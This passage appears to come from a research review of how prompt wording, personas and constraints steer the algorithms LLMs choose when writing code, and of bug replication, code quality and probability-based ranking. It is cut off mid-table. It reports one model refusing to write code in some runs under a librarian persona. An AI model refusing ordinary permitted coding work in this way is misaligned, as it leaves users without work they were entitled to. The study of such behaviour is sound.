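For each combination of model, task and cue type, Narula and colleagues calculated the largest difference in any family's share between any two cue values. They call this the steering capacity. Across 930 combinations for the five API models, the median was 40 percentage points and the mean was 50.

| Model | Mean capacity | Median capacity | Combinations above 15 points |
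|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.5 | 80 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 40 | 77% |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.7 | 50 | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3 | 100 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 38.1 | 0 | 49% |

GPT-4o used the same mix of algorithms whatever the cue in at least half of the combinations, and often changed completely in the rest.

These figures overstate the typical effect, because each is the difference between the highest and lowest shares in small samples. With five runs per prompt, a single unusual program moves a share by 20 points, more than the study's 15-point threshold for steering. If a model used a second algorithm 10% of the time regardless of the cue, the largest gap across nine cue values, with five runs of each, would average 32 points and would exceed 15 points 99% of the time.

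This matters most for the cues that were meant to be irrelevant (team names, project codenames, colours and random identifiers). Their mean capacity was 26 points and their median was 0. Each of these cue types had nine or ten values, so chance could account for much of that mean. Chance cannot account for the results for cues that bear on the code (constraints, personas, project contexts and imports), which had a mean of 67 points and a median of 100. A capacity of 100 means that all classified programs used one family under one cue and none did under another. Even if a model chose between two algorithms at random with equal probability, five cue values with five runs each would produce a capacity of 100 only about 2% of the time.

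The Fibonacci results are better evidence than the 26-point mean that irrelevant words can matter. Without a cue, about 35% of the pooled Fibonacci programs used the two-variable loop. With a random identifier in the prompt, 68% to 84% did, depending on the identifier. The no-cue share was unstable, reaching 46% in the persona experiment, where the baseline prompt should have been the same. But this 11-point difference is much smaller than the rise of at least 33 points with an identifier. It is unclear why a meaningless reference number would make the conventional solution more common.

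The temperature setting adds further doubt. Narula and colleagues give a temperature of zero for all five API models. However, a user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that a model in that family accepts only the default of 1. A user in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that a chat version does accept the setting, so the restriction may depend on the version. If GPT-5 ran at 1, its five repetitions contain ordinary sampling variation, which would help explain why so many of its combinations exceed 15 points.

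The researchers varied the temperature for two local models and concluded that steering persists. The mean capacity of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B rose from 49.7 points at temperature 0 to 64.7 at temperature 1. These models ran only once per prompt, so the more random sampling at higher temperatures would raise the figure even if the cues had no effect.

### Meaning and typography

Narula and colleagues tested whether a cue works through its meaning or through its surface form, such as capital letters. They wrote four versions of a cue about speed for the Fibonacci task. Without the cue, no program used matrix exponentiation, the fastest of the five methods. The share rose to 14% with the version in capitals, 15% with one styled as code, 17% with one that called the function performance-sensitive, and 41% with one in natural language. The researchers conclude that the effect comes from the cue's meaning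 and that surface form adds almost nothing.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, since all four versions moved the choice in the direction their meaning suggests. The second half is less secure, because the gap between the natural-language version and the capitals is 26 points, larger than the gap between the capitals and no cue. With 35 runs per version, some of this gap is noise, but the data do not show that form is negligible.

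Most other cues also shifted the programs in the direction their meaning suggests. Importing functools, a Python module that includes a cache, raised the share of memoised recursion from 17% to 83%. Calling the project a prototype raised the use of eval for parsing arithmetic expressions to 70%, compared with 6% when the context was a job interview. Eval, a built-in function that runs text as code, makes the task trivial but is dangerous if the text comes from an untrusted user. The prototype programs passed the tests 97% of the time and the interview programs 63%, so a developer who relied on the tests would have favoured the riskier shortcut.

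### Changes that a pass rate misses

For each of four HumanEval problems, three API models each wrote five programs with a speed cue, five with a readability cue and five with no cue. The algorithm changed with the cue in five of the 12 combinations of problem and model. When asked for all prime numbers below n, Claude Sonnet 4 used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime, in all five runs with the speed cue. In all five runs with the readability cue, it used trial division, which checks each number for divisors. Pass@1 was 1.0 with both cues.

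In the study's rate-limiting task, the memory cue also changed correctness. It cut the share of sliding-window programs from 90% to 4%, and 71% now used counters that group requests into blocks of time. These shares include programs that failed, and the pass rate fell from 68% to 11%, with only four of 35 programs passing under the cue. Narula and colleagues present the result as evidence that steering extends to applied work, but it mostly shows a move from correct programs to incorrect ones. The tree-traversal and prime-number results are much better evidence of a choice among correct programs.

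### When a hint at sophistication hurts

The academic persona cast the model as a professor of computer science who prefers "algorithms with proven bounds". On the Fibonacci task, it raised the pooled share of matrix exponentiation from 0% to 43% and lowered the pass rate from 100% to 80%. The junior persona, which included a stated preference for simple approaches, produced the two-variable loop every time and always passed.

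Given the professor prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote correct matrix exponentiation in every run, while Gemini 3 Flash used naive recursion and also passed. GPT-5 tried matrix exponentiation in four of five runs, and all five of its programs failed. When the prompt asked for matrix exponentiation by name, GPT-5 wrote it correctly in all five runs, so it had not failed because it was unable to write the algorithm.

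Across the study, 17 Fibonacci programs attempted matrix exponentiation and failed, and in 15 of them the error was at n = 2 or below. These small inputs are easy to get wrong. For instance, a program that raises the matrix to the power n − 1 needs a separate rule for n = 0.

The drop to 80% comes from seven failures in 35 runs, five of them by GPT-5. Across all tasks and cues, the share of sophisticated algorithms had almost no correlation with the pass rate (about 0.09). In their discussion, Narula and colleagues sensibly treat an expert persona as a risk for particular models on particular tasks.

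The GPT-4o result for this persona did not reproduce. In the main experiment, two of its five programs used matrix exponentiation, two filled a table and one used naive recursion. In the follow-up, all 20 used the two-variable loop. The researchers suspect that the provider changed the model between the two experiments.

They also looked at the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to individual tokens. With the academic persona, the probabilities of tokens such as "matrix" and "exponent" peaked at between 76% and 99.9%, although every program used the loop. GPT-4o probably wrote these words in comments, perhaps with "exponent" as the start of "exponential", because a model almost always writes a token to which it gives a probability of 99.9%. The high probabilities therefore don't show that it came close to using matrix exponentiation.

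### What the stress tests measured

Across the two stress tests, 26.5% of naively recursive programs failed, but the rate was much lower for Fibonacci (36 of 443, or 8.1%) than for tree traversal (699 of 2,332, or 30.0%). Other methods also failed on the deep tree, at rates of 19% for an explicit stack and 20% for Morris traversal, so recursion added about 11 points to the failure rate.

The Fibonacci results are hard to reconcile with how the algorithms work. Naive recursion makes 48 million calls at n = 36, which usually takes standard Python longer than the one-second limit, yet 92% of the programs labelled as naive recursion passed. Memoised recursion needs fewer than a hundred calls, but 132 of the 265 programs with that label (49.8%) failed. The syntax-tree classifier, which is 87% accurate, may have confused the two kinds of recursion, or the programs may have failed for reasons unrelated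 to speed. Narula and colleagues estimate that random labelling errors add about five points of uncertainty to a pooled share, but systematic confusion between two families would not average out as random errors do.

Recursion certainly does become a liability on large inputs, but these tests do not give a reliable estimate of how often.

### Asking for the algorithm by name

The simplest way to get a particular algorithm is to name it in the prompt. Prompts did this in 120 runs across three tasks and three API models, and all 120 programs passed. By the classifier's exact labels, 73 programs used the requested algorithm. The count rises to 118 if it includes labels that differ only in how specific they are, such as when the prompt requests dynamic programming and the program fills a table from the bottom up. In the other two runs, GPT-5 used an explicit stack when the prompt requested Morris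 traversal.

Naming an algorithm in the request does not always determine which program the model produces. In their summary for a general audience, Narula and colleagues write that naming the algorithm "eliminates the lottery", which is too strong a claim to base on three textbook tasks. On the contest problems studied by Jangra and Muresan, naming the less usual paradigm brought its share to only 35%. "Morris traversal" identifies a specific procedure that appears in many textbooks, which a label such as "greedy" does not. Naming also requires the developer to know the alternatives and pick the right one, and many people use a coding assistant because they lack that knowledge.

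When naming the algorithm is impractical, stating a constraint seems to work better than assigning a persona. In seven cases, the researchers combined a persona with a constraint that pointed to a different algorithm. The resulting program matched the constraint in four cases and the persona in one.

### Related results on other models

No direct replication with algorithm families on newer models seems to exist, but three studies test parts of the claim.

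The closest study is *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, a preprint by Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) from Bluebear Security, a security company. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 biographies several paragraphs long and had each model solve 12 programming tasks five times per biography. They registered their main hypotheses in advance. A minimalist engineer's biography shortened Opus's responses by 30% and GPT-5.5's by 25%, though it mentioned that his code was usually short. A research librarian's biography mainly affected Opus, which opened most responses with a disclaimer about not being a programmer and wrote no code in 12 of 60. Its average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 wrote the code as usual. So personas still affect newer models, and the effect still depends heavily on the model. Salomon and colleagues did not record which algorithms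 the programs used.

Details irrelevant to the code appear to have small effects on correctness. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, described the user's nationality, gender and experience in 18 ways and collected more than 35,000 programs. Compared with a neutral prompt, these descriptions lowered the pass rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 1.5 points and raised that of GPT-OSS-120B by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Differences in style and maintainability were negligible. Much larger shifts followed the professor persona, which included a preference about algorithms.

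*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka et al., 2025) first measured how similar programs were across several runs of the same prompt, a baseline the algorithm study needed, and then introduced typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases. At temperature zero, programs by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a structural similarity of about 0.9 when the prompt stayed the same. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms clearly lowered the similarity, but further replacements changed little. On 22 open-ended tasks written for the study, similarity was only about 0.7 for identical prompts and fell below 0.5 once 10% of the prompt was altered. Programs for older LeetCode problems, which the models had probably seen in training, were the most stable. The measure compares syntax trees, so a drop may reflect a new algorithm or just a different arrangement of the same one.

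### What remains of a default solution

A model can choose the same program every time it gets one exact prompt and still choose a different one when the wording changes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o used recursion for the tree in 20 out of 20 runs, but they switched to Morris traversal just as consistently when the prompt included a sentence about memory.

Prompt wording affects how far the comparisons with human code extend. The prompt in Jangra and Muresan's study asked for an efficient solution, which is a cue about speed. Without that word, the models might have matched the human majority more or less often. Rerunning a sample of their problems with several neutral wordings could test whether the same approach remains the most common. Until someone does this, a model's default is best understood as its usual solution under a stated prompt. A coding assistant may have a different default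 because its system prompt and open files accompany every request.

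## When is the usual program the wrong one?

Writing the familiar program does no harm as long as it is correct, but it becomes an error when the request differs from what programmers usually want.

### Squaring a sum

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested Codex with methods that psychologists developed to study human errors of judgement. In one experiment, they asked it for functions that combine an operation on two numbers (sum, difference or product) with an operation on one number (square, cube, quadruple or square root). This gives 12 pairs, and the operations in each pair can go in either order. Programmers often square before adding, for instance to compute a distance or a variance, so Jones and Steinhardt expected Codex to use this order even when the prompt asked for the reverse.

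Reversing the order cut accuracy from 50% to 17%. For the pairs where the reversal led to an error, 75% of the outputs were the solution to the usual request. In one example, the prompt asks for a function that squares the sum of its inputs. Codex gives the function a fitting name, square_sum, but squares each input before adding. For the inputs 3 and 4, the correct answer is (3 + 4)² = 49, while Codex's program returns 3² + 4² = 25. For inputs x and y, the two answers differ by 2xy, so both programs would pass a test suite in which every case had a zero input.

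With one prompt per pair, the sample is only 12 programs, so 50% and 17% mean six and two correct. In at least four of the pairs, the order doesn't change the result. For example, the square of a product equals the product of the squares. Codex solved only two of the reversed requests, so it failed on at least two where the usual order would have given the right answer. Confusing the two orders can't explain those failures, unless the researchers scored the form of the expression rather than its value.

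Jones and Steinhardt conjectured that the usual order is more frequent on GitHub, but they did not count how often each order appears there. Their best evidence is a control experiment whose prompt gave the function's name and then described the function in a comment. Codex's accuracy over both orders was 54.1%, which corresponds to 13 of 24 programs. Three of the 11 errors replaced the unusual order with the usual one, and none did the reverse. If Codex had applied the operations in the order the words appear, it would also have turned "sums the squares" into a squared sum. This suggests that familiarity with the usual order caused the three errors, though three is a very small sample.

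In a related experiment, Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex on functions whose names conflicted with their descriptions. Codex wrote correct functions for the sum, difference and product of two numbers every time. When they asked for the same functions under names such as product_plus_2, in 90 combinations, accuracy fell to 4.4%, and 80% of the programs did what the name suggested. Three of the combinations appear to contain no conflict, since a sum called sum_plus_0 is still a sum, and these could account for most of the four correct answers. The researchers suggest that code on GitHub may match a function's name more often than its description. This is plausible because programmers often change code without updating the comments, but nobody counted how often code matches each one, either.

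### Bugs that programmers made first

Public code contains mistakes as well as conventions. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, studied bugs a programmer can fix by changing a single statement, such as a call to the wrong method. They took 16,899 such bugs from the history of popular Java projects, gave a model the code leading up to each one, and checked whether the model's continuation matched the original bug or the later fix.

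The largest Codex model reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, a ratio of 1.96. The other 10,180 continuations matched neither. The researchers inspected 401 of these by hand and judged about 90% to be simply wrong, 5% equivalent to the fix and 3% equivalent to the bug. Counting the equivalents would lower the ratio to about 1.75. Among the open models, the ratio ranged from 2.10 for the smallest PolyCoder to 1.30 for the largest CodeGen.

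The two-to-one ratio of bugs to correct lines applies only to places where a programmer had already made a bug of this kind, which happens about once in 1,600 lines. A model that imitates programmers will tend to repeat their mistakes in these places. Codex also assigned about as much probability to the known bugs it wrote as to the known fixes, so its probabilities can't be used to tell them apart.

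Inserting one comment before the statement improved the ratio to 1.03. The number of fixes more than doubled, to 5,149, while the number of bugs rose by 20%. Another model had generated these comments from the corrected code, so they may have revealed part of the answer. But comments generated from the buggy code also helped Codex, bringing the ratio to about 1.56. Such comments made the ratio 13% to 19% worse for the smaller open models.

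Somewhat later models show similar results. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, the code leading up to each of 546 known bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java defects. On average, a model completed 151 lines correctly and 149 with a bug. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the original bug (83% for GPT-4o). GPT-4 completed 12% of the bug-prone lines correctly, compared with 30% of lines in ordinary code.

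Guo and colleagues could not run these fragments, so they compared each line's text with the buggy and corrected versions. The high figure for GPT-4o suggests that it recalled the historical bugs, since a model making its own mistakes would rarely match them character for character. However, lines of code are often short, and a fix may change only one name, which leaves few ways to get the line wrong. Researchers also use Defects4J so widely that its buggy versions may appear online more often than ordinary bugs do. Lines that a programmer got wrong are probably harder than average, which could also help explain the gap between 12% and 30%.

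### Errors already in the prompt

A bug in the surrounding code can lead a model to write another bug in the continuation. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse programs when the examples in its prompt had subtle bugs than when they were correct, and that the gap grew with model size. Telling the model to write correct code helped only a little. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) extended the test to unfinished programs and found that potential bugs in the given part significantly lowered every model's performance.

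This is probably because a base model predicts how a file continues, and the rest of a carelessly written file tends to be careless too. A larger model predicts the rest more accurately, which would explain why the gap grew.

A code model can also copy irrelevant code from the prompt instead of solving the task. Jones and Steinhardt placed an unrelated function before each HumanEval problem. When that function ended in a line that raises a "not implemented" error, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%, and 91.7% of its programs contained the same line. Without the extra function, only 1.4% did, so the line's frequency in human code explains little of this result.

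### A familiar convention against a stated rule

In the studies of known bugs, the correct line may have been hard to work out. Other experiments remove this difficulty by changing a rule of the programming language and telling the model about the change.

Python lets a programmer reassign the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures length and `len` displays text, so a program must call `len(print(x))` to display the length of x. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from GitHub and added a swap like this before each one. They compared the probability a model assigned to the original function body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to a body corrected for the swap.

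Every model whose probabilities were available assigned a higher probability to the wrong version. In two families, OPT and the original GPT-3, the larger models favoured it more strongly. Probabilities were not available for four chat models, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. The two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and the two OpenAI models less than 4%.

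The two versions use the same algorithm and differ only in two names, so neither is harder to devise. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence for the effect of familiarity. But the case is extreme, because hardly any human programmer would swap "len" and "print", and a careful reader might take the line that swaps them for a mistake.

One-based indexing is a more natural change. Python numbers the items of a list from zero, while languages such as R and MATLAB number them from one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked four models to solve the HumanEval problems in an invented language, ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts from one. For 53 of the 164 problems, the reference Python program fails its tests under the new rule. These are the problems where the usual program is certainly wrong:

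| Model | Python, one attempt | ThonPy, one attempt | Python, ten attempts | ThonPy, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 25.1% | 81.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude | 47.6% | 15.7% | 74.0% | 41.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 29.2% | 7.4% | 55.3% | 21.0% |

The ten-attempt columns give pass@10. For GPT-4, the rise from 40.5% to 64.9% shows that on many problems it could write a program that followed the new rule but often wrote one that didn't.

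A model may also fail because the instruction had no effect on it. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked models for the results of very simple ThonPy programs, such as one that looks up an item in a list. GPT-4 got 91% right when it reasoned step by step, so the instruction did affect its answers. GPT-3.5 got only 26% right and Claude 37%, so their low scores in the table may not come from a preference for the usual program.

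Even for GPT-4, some of the failures behind the drop may have been ordinary Python programs, and others may have been faulty attempts to shift every index by one. The published scores do not separate the two, but sorting the failed programs would show how much of the drop came from writing ordinary Python.

### What newer models do with unusual instructions

The tests of swapped functions and one-based indexing used models from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. More recent studies have mostly tested instead whether a model follows an instruction that rules out its default way of doing a task.

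*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested combinations of models on 12 tasks with six constraints each. Two constraints in each task opposed what a model would probably do by default. For instance, one required a token-bucket rate limiter where a simple counter is the obvious choice. Over 247 runs, the models met 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the opposing ones.

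Tang attributes 36 of the 47 failures to default habits, and all 36 come from two tasks about web interfaces. The prompts required CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in separate files, but the programs put the styling directly into the page code in 17 of 21 runs of one task and 19 of 21 runs of the other.

The first of these tasks also required the whole program to be in a single file, which is incompatible with CSS Modules. Tang attributes only five failures to that conflict, although it was present in every run. The second task is better evidence that a habit can persist despite an explicit ban.

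In a further test, Opus worked under eight bans on common Python features, with nine runs for each. It followed seven of the bans in every run. The eighth ruled out urllib, a standard library for working with web addresses, and all nine programs broke it. They opened the network connection by hand, as the prompt asked, but imported part of urllib to split the address into its components. Tang notes that the ban's breadth may have contributed, since it covered the whole library but was mainly meant to stop the program from using the library's download functions.

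These results come from automated pattern matching, which first found 73 failures, and 47 after corrections to the scoring rules. Tang also had Opus review finished programs. Opus disagreed with the automated scores 40 times and was more lenient in 29 of those cases. This comparison seems to use scores from before the corrections, so Opus may sometimes have been right.

Tang's results suggest that recent models usually follow a clear instruction not to use a common tool, but the results don't show the same for algorithms. In Jangra and Muresan's study, most programs did not use the less common paradigm even when the prompt named it. Leaving out a logging library takes little more than a different function call, while a greedy solution to a problem people usually solve with dynamic programming may require a new idea.

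An instruction can also conflict with the code around it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with 40 small Python projects. The existing code in each project follows one set of conventions, and a file of instructions for the coding agent specifies the opposite set. Each convention appears in the code of some projects and in the instructions of others, so a model's general preference for one convention cannot decide the outcome. As the title indicates, the agents follow the outdated instructions instead of the code. The paper proposes a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code and report any inconsistency.

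Here the agent gives the instruction too much weight, the reverse of Codex's mistake with the squared sum. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) examines a harsher case, in which the instruction attributes a fault to the wrong part of the program. After writing its repair, the model answers a separate prompt about whether the instruction identified the real cause. The answer helps distinguish a model that cannot detect the false lead from one that can but follows it anyway. The paper's subtitle uses the term "blind obedience" for this behaviour, so better instruction-following may have replaced some errors of habit with errors of compliance.

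Some habits come from something other than how often a pattern appears in human code. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of requests that go against a model's training, includes requests for code without comments. Its explanation is that the people who prepare examples for supervised fine-tuning favour thorough comments. A model could therefore comment its programs more heavily than most programmers do, because its developers selected for thorough comments.

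### Separating typical programs from human-like mistakes

Some wrong programs are correct answers to a more common request. Others contain mistakes that people also make, such as forgetting an edge case. These mistakes may depend little on how often a pattern appears in human code.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, analysed 557 incorrect HumanEval solutions by six models. One task is to check whether two words contain the same characters. StarCoder's program sorted the letters of both words and compared the results, so it wrongly required each letter to occur equally often in both. This is the standard way to check for anagrams, so the model may well have written the solution to a better-known problem.

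Another task is to convert a number to a different base. GPT-3.5 wrote a loop that keeps dividing the number until it reaches zero. If the number starts at zero, the loop never runs and the program returns an empty string. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake, and we don't need to assume that the faulty version is more common than the correct one.

Many errors could be explained either by the model solving an easier problem or by it writing the more common program. Jones and Steinhardt asked Codex for programs that delete every file importing all of several named packages. With one or two packages, 90% of the programs were correct. With three or more, at least 80% would have deleted files that should have stayed, often because they checked for any one of the packages or only for the first. Jones and Steinhardt compare this to people replacing a difficult question with an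 easier one. But human code probably also searches for a single import more often than for a combination.

A preference for common code should lead models with similar training data to make similar errors. Wang and colleagues found that models made errors in similar parts of their programs, but the causes varied greatly between models, even on the same task. Most of the errors involved several lines and would have needed substantial changes to fix. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise concludes that a model's bugs depend heavily on its architecture and training data. Because architecture also matters, the popularity of a pattern can explain only some of these errors.

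The swapped functions are this section's strongest evidence for typicality, because the wrong program is exactly the usual one and the correct program is no harder to devise. The squared sum is a plausible example, but there is too little data to confirm it. The one-line bugs are weaker evidence, since a model may reproduce a bug because it saw that file in training, because the preceding code makes the bug more likely, or because the correct line is hard to work out. Jesse and colleagues found that the bugs Codex reproduced had taken a median of 265 commits (saved changes) to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. The longer-lived bugs may look more convincing to both people and models, or others may have had more time to copy them because they stayed in public code longer.

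Researchers could test whether frequency causes such errors by training two models on corpora that differ only in how often each order of squaring and adding occurs.

### Defects in programs that pass

A program can meet its specification and still be insecure, hard to change or unsuitable for large inputs, as were the recursive programs that failed Narula and colleagues' stress tests. Functional tests usually miss such defects.

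Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, looked for such defects without running the programs. They collected 65,663 Python solutions by 73 models to the contest problems in LiveCodeBench and examined them with three code-review tools. Pylint reports breaches of coding conventions and suspicious code, Radon measures size and complexity, and SonarQube looks for problems with maintainability, reliability and security. The following averages are for hard problems and include programs that failed the tests. The figures per 100 lines are calculated from the published averages.

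| Model | Pylint findings per program | Findings per 100 lines of code | Comment lines per program | Maintainability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 9.6 | 26 | 11.4 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 | 39 | 17.4 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4 | 30 | 0.0 | 43 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 61.9 | 125 | 0.0 | 42 |

Radon's maintainability index runs from 0 to 100 (higher is better). Its formula gives credit for comments, which probably explains part of the gap between the first two models and the others. Most Pylint findings concern conventions, such as naming, and would not affect a user. But for the Nemotron model, 47 of the 62 findings per program were warnings about questionable constructions.

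These models differ far more in style than one would expect if each reproduced the average of human code. Two wrote almost no comments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 17 lines of comments per program. The developers' later training probably shaped these habits, as the code-comment example in *Inverse IFEval* suggests.

Whether o3's code gets worse on harder problems depends on whether one counts findings per program or per line. Findings rise from 6.4 per program on easy problems to 9.6 on hard ones, but the programs also become three times as long, so findings per 100 lines fall from 52 to 26.

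Failed programs can look short and simple because they are unfinished, so Huang and colleagues also analysed the correct programs separately. They conclude that correctness often involves structural trade-offs and does not consistently go with simpler code. Developers who select programs by test results therefore can't expect to get the most maintainable ones.

None of the three tools measures speed, and a low complexity score can be misleading. Radon's complexity measure counts the branches in a program. Naive recursion for Fibonacci numbers needs only one branch, so it scores better than matrix exponentiation, which is much faster.

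Security is also hard to judge from these data. SonarQube's security findings average 0.00 per program for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 at every difficulty level. But contest programs mostly read and print numbers, so they offer few opportunities for a vulnerability, and the result is almost no evidence about code that handles passwords or uploaded files. Jesse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Codex reproduced vulnerabilities from its training data, and the same could happen in that kind of code.

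Static tools can still catch some dangerous shortcuts that tests reward. For example, Pylint warns about eval whether or not the program passes its tests. Eval is the risky shortcut in Narula and colleagues' parsing task.

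## Is the program a model finds most probable also the most likely to be correct?

A developer who samples several programs but has no tests with known answers might pick the one to which the model gave the highest probability. That program may not have the most probable behaviour, just as it may not belong to the most probable algorithm family.

Suppose twenty programs have a probability of 2% each and all behave the same way. Another program has a probability of 10% and behaves differently. The remaining 50% belongs to programs that match neither behaviour. Picking the most probable program selects the one at 10%. Grouping programs by their outputs and picking the most probable group selects the twenty, which total 40%. If the task has one right answer for each input, at most one of these choices is correct.

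Nobody can list every text a model might write, so the group sizes come from a sample. With the probabilities above, the 40% behaviour outnumbers the 10% behaviour about 97% of the time in a sample of 20 programs, but only 76% of the time in a sample of five.

The argument for trusting the larger group is that correct programs must all return the same output, while programs with unrelated mistakes usually return different outputs. This argument doesn't apply to programs that share a mistake.

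### Ranking programs by log-probability

To rank programs by probability, a researcher samples several from the model and records the probability it gave to each token. A program's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, and the program with the highest mean ranks first.

Without the division by length, short programs have an advantage. If one program has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has 60 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the first is more probable overall (about 1.2% against 0.2%), but the second has the higher mean log-probability (−0.11 against −0.22). The program ranked first by the mean is therefore not always the most probable text. The mean is also biased toward programs with long stretches of routine code, which a model predicts easily.

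In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's more probable programs are more likely to be correct, using HumanEval and a version of Codex that they had fine-tuned on correct, self-contained functions. A single sample passed the tests on 37.7% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability per token out of 100 raised this to 44.5%, while at least one of the 100 passed on 77.5%. Ranking by the mean achieved about a sixth of the possible gain. Ranking by the total log-probability, without dividing by the number of tokens, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

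### Grouping programs by what they do

To choose a program by behaviour, a researcher runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups those with identical outputs and returns any program from the largest group. This requires inputs but no expected outputs.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used a stricter check called symbolic execution, in which a tool treats the input as an unknown and searches for a value on which two programs differ. If it finds none within ten seconds, the programs go in the same group, so some programs are grouped together only because they are hard to analyse.

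They sampled five programs per problem from LiveCodeBench and computed an uncertainty score for each problem by adding up −log p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the probability. The score is zero when all five programs agree. Ordinary entropy also multiplies each term by p, so improbable groups add little to it. In one example, CodeGen 6B wrote three programs, each wrong in a different way, with shares of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Ordinary entropy would be almost zero, which suggests high confidence, but the uncertainty score is 7.4 because it mainly measures how many different behaviours appear.

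The table shows how each signal correlated with the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed on easy problems:

| Signal | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | CodeGen 6B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, with samples weighted by mean log-probability | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Uncertainty, with all samples weighted equally | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| The model's probability for its top-ranked program | 0.17 | 0.02 |

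The correlations for GPT-3.5 were similar on medium and hard problems. Weighting the samples by probability made little difference, so nearly all of the useful information came from agreement among the programs.

These correlations compare different problems. They show that a model tends to solve the problems on which its samples agree, but not that the largest group of samples on a given problem is correct. They also do not contradict the Codex result, which compared samples for the same problem. Probability may help to choose between two programs for one task but reveal little about which of two tasks the model has solved.

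The log-probability baseline may also have been unfairly weak. In Sharma and David's main example, three correct programs of about seven lines have total log-probabilities between −582 and −624. Even if each had 200 tokens, roughly the average for this model's answers, the typical token would have a probability of only about 5%. This is oddly low for text the model produced itself.

### Probability as a measure of confidence

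Sharma and David also used their uncertainty score to decide when a model should withhold its answer. They chose a threshold on some of the problems and applied it to the rest, counting an answer as good if it passed at least 90% of the tests. The decision was right 81.2% of the time with the uncertainty score and 36.5% with the model's probability, which is worse than a coin toss. They report the rate of bad answers let through as 0.01%, which can't be right because a single error among the benchmark's 831 problems would exceed 0.1%. Their other figures imply a rate of about 1%, which is still low.

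A threshold works only if a score means roughly the same thing across problems. Calibration is a stronger requirement. Of the answers to which a model assigns a 70% chance of being correct, 70% should be correct. The probability of a program's text can't be used as its chance of being correct. A program of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of about 1 in 28,000, even if it is certainly correct. The share of samples that agree is a more natural candidate, but someone would still have to check how often a 70% majority is right.

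Feedback training could spoil calibration without changing which program ranks first. Suppose a model's most probable behaviour has a probability of 60% on every task and is correct on 60% of tasks. If training raises that probability to 95% on every task, the model's first choice stays the same and is still right 60% of the time. Anyone who used the agreement among its samples as a measure of confidence would then overestimate its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

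### Reading correctness from a model's internal states

A model may compute information about correctness that does not show in its output probabilities. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for such information in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the program must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. With positions counted from zero, as in the benchmark, the answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 12. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to an incorrect program, which uses positions one and three and returns 1, than to a correct one.

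Their method starts with pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. As the model reads each program, the researchers record its hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the network computes, at the last token. They subtract one program's numbers from the other's in every pair, then use principal component analysis to find, for each layer, the direction in which these differences vary most. They use further pairs to choose the layer that best separates correct from incorrect programs. To score a new program, they measure how far its hidden state lies along that layer's direction.

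In the first experiment, each model had to pick a correct program out of four. On 457 tasks from BigCodeBench, a library-heavy benchmark, selecting by mean log-probability gave the correct program only 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 50% to 56% for the internal signal.

Guessing would score 25%, so models that scored 5% must have systematically assigned higher probabilities to the wrong programs. This is probably because the correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from other language models, whose code is probably closer to what a model would generate. The internal signal had an advantage because its training pairs also set reference solutions against failed model output, so it could have learned to recognise reference solutions instead of correct code.

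The second experiment removes this difference. Each model wrote ten programs per task and ranked them itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the model's top-ranked program passed. A single language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect programs in the synthetic pairs in the last column.

| Benchmark and model | Random choice | Mean log-probability | Internal signal, from pairs in the same benchmark | Internal signal, from synthetic pairs |
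|---|---|---|---|---|
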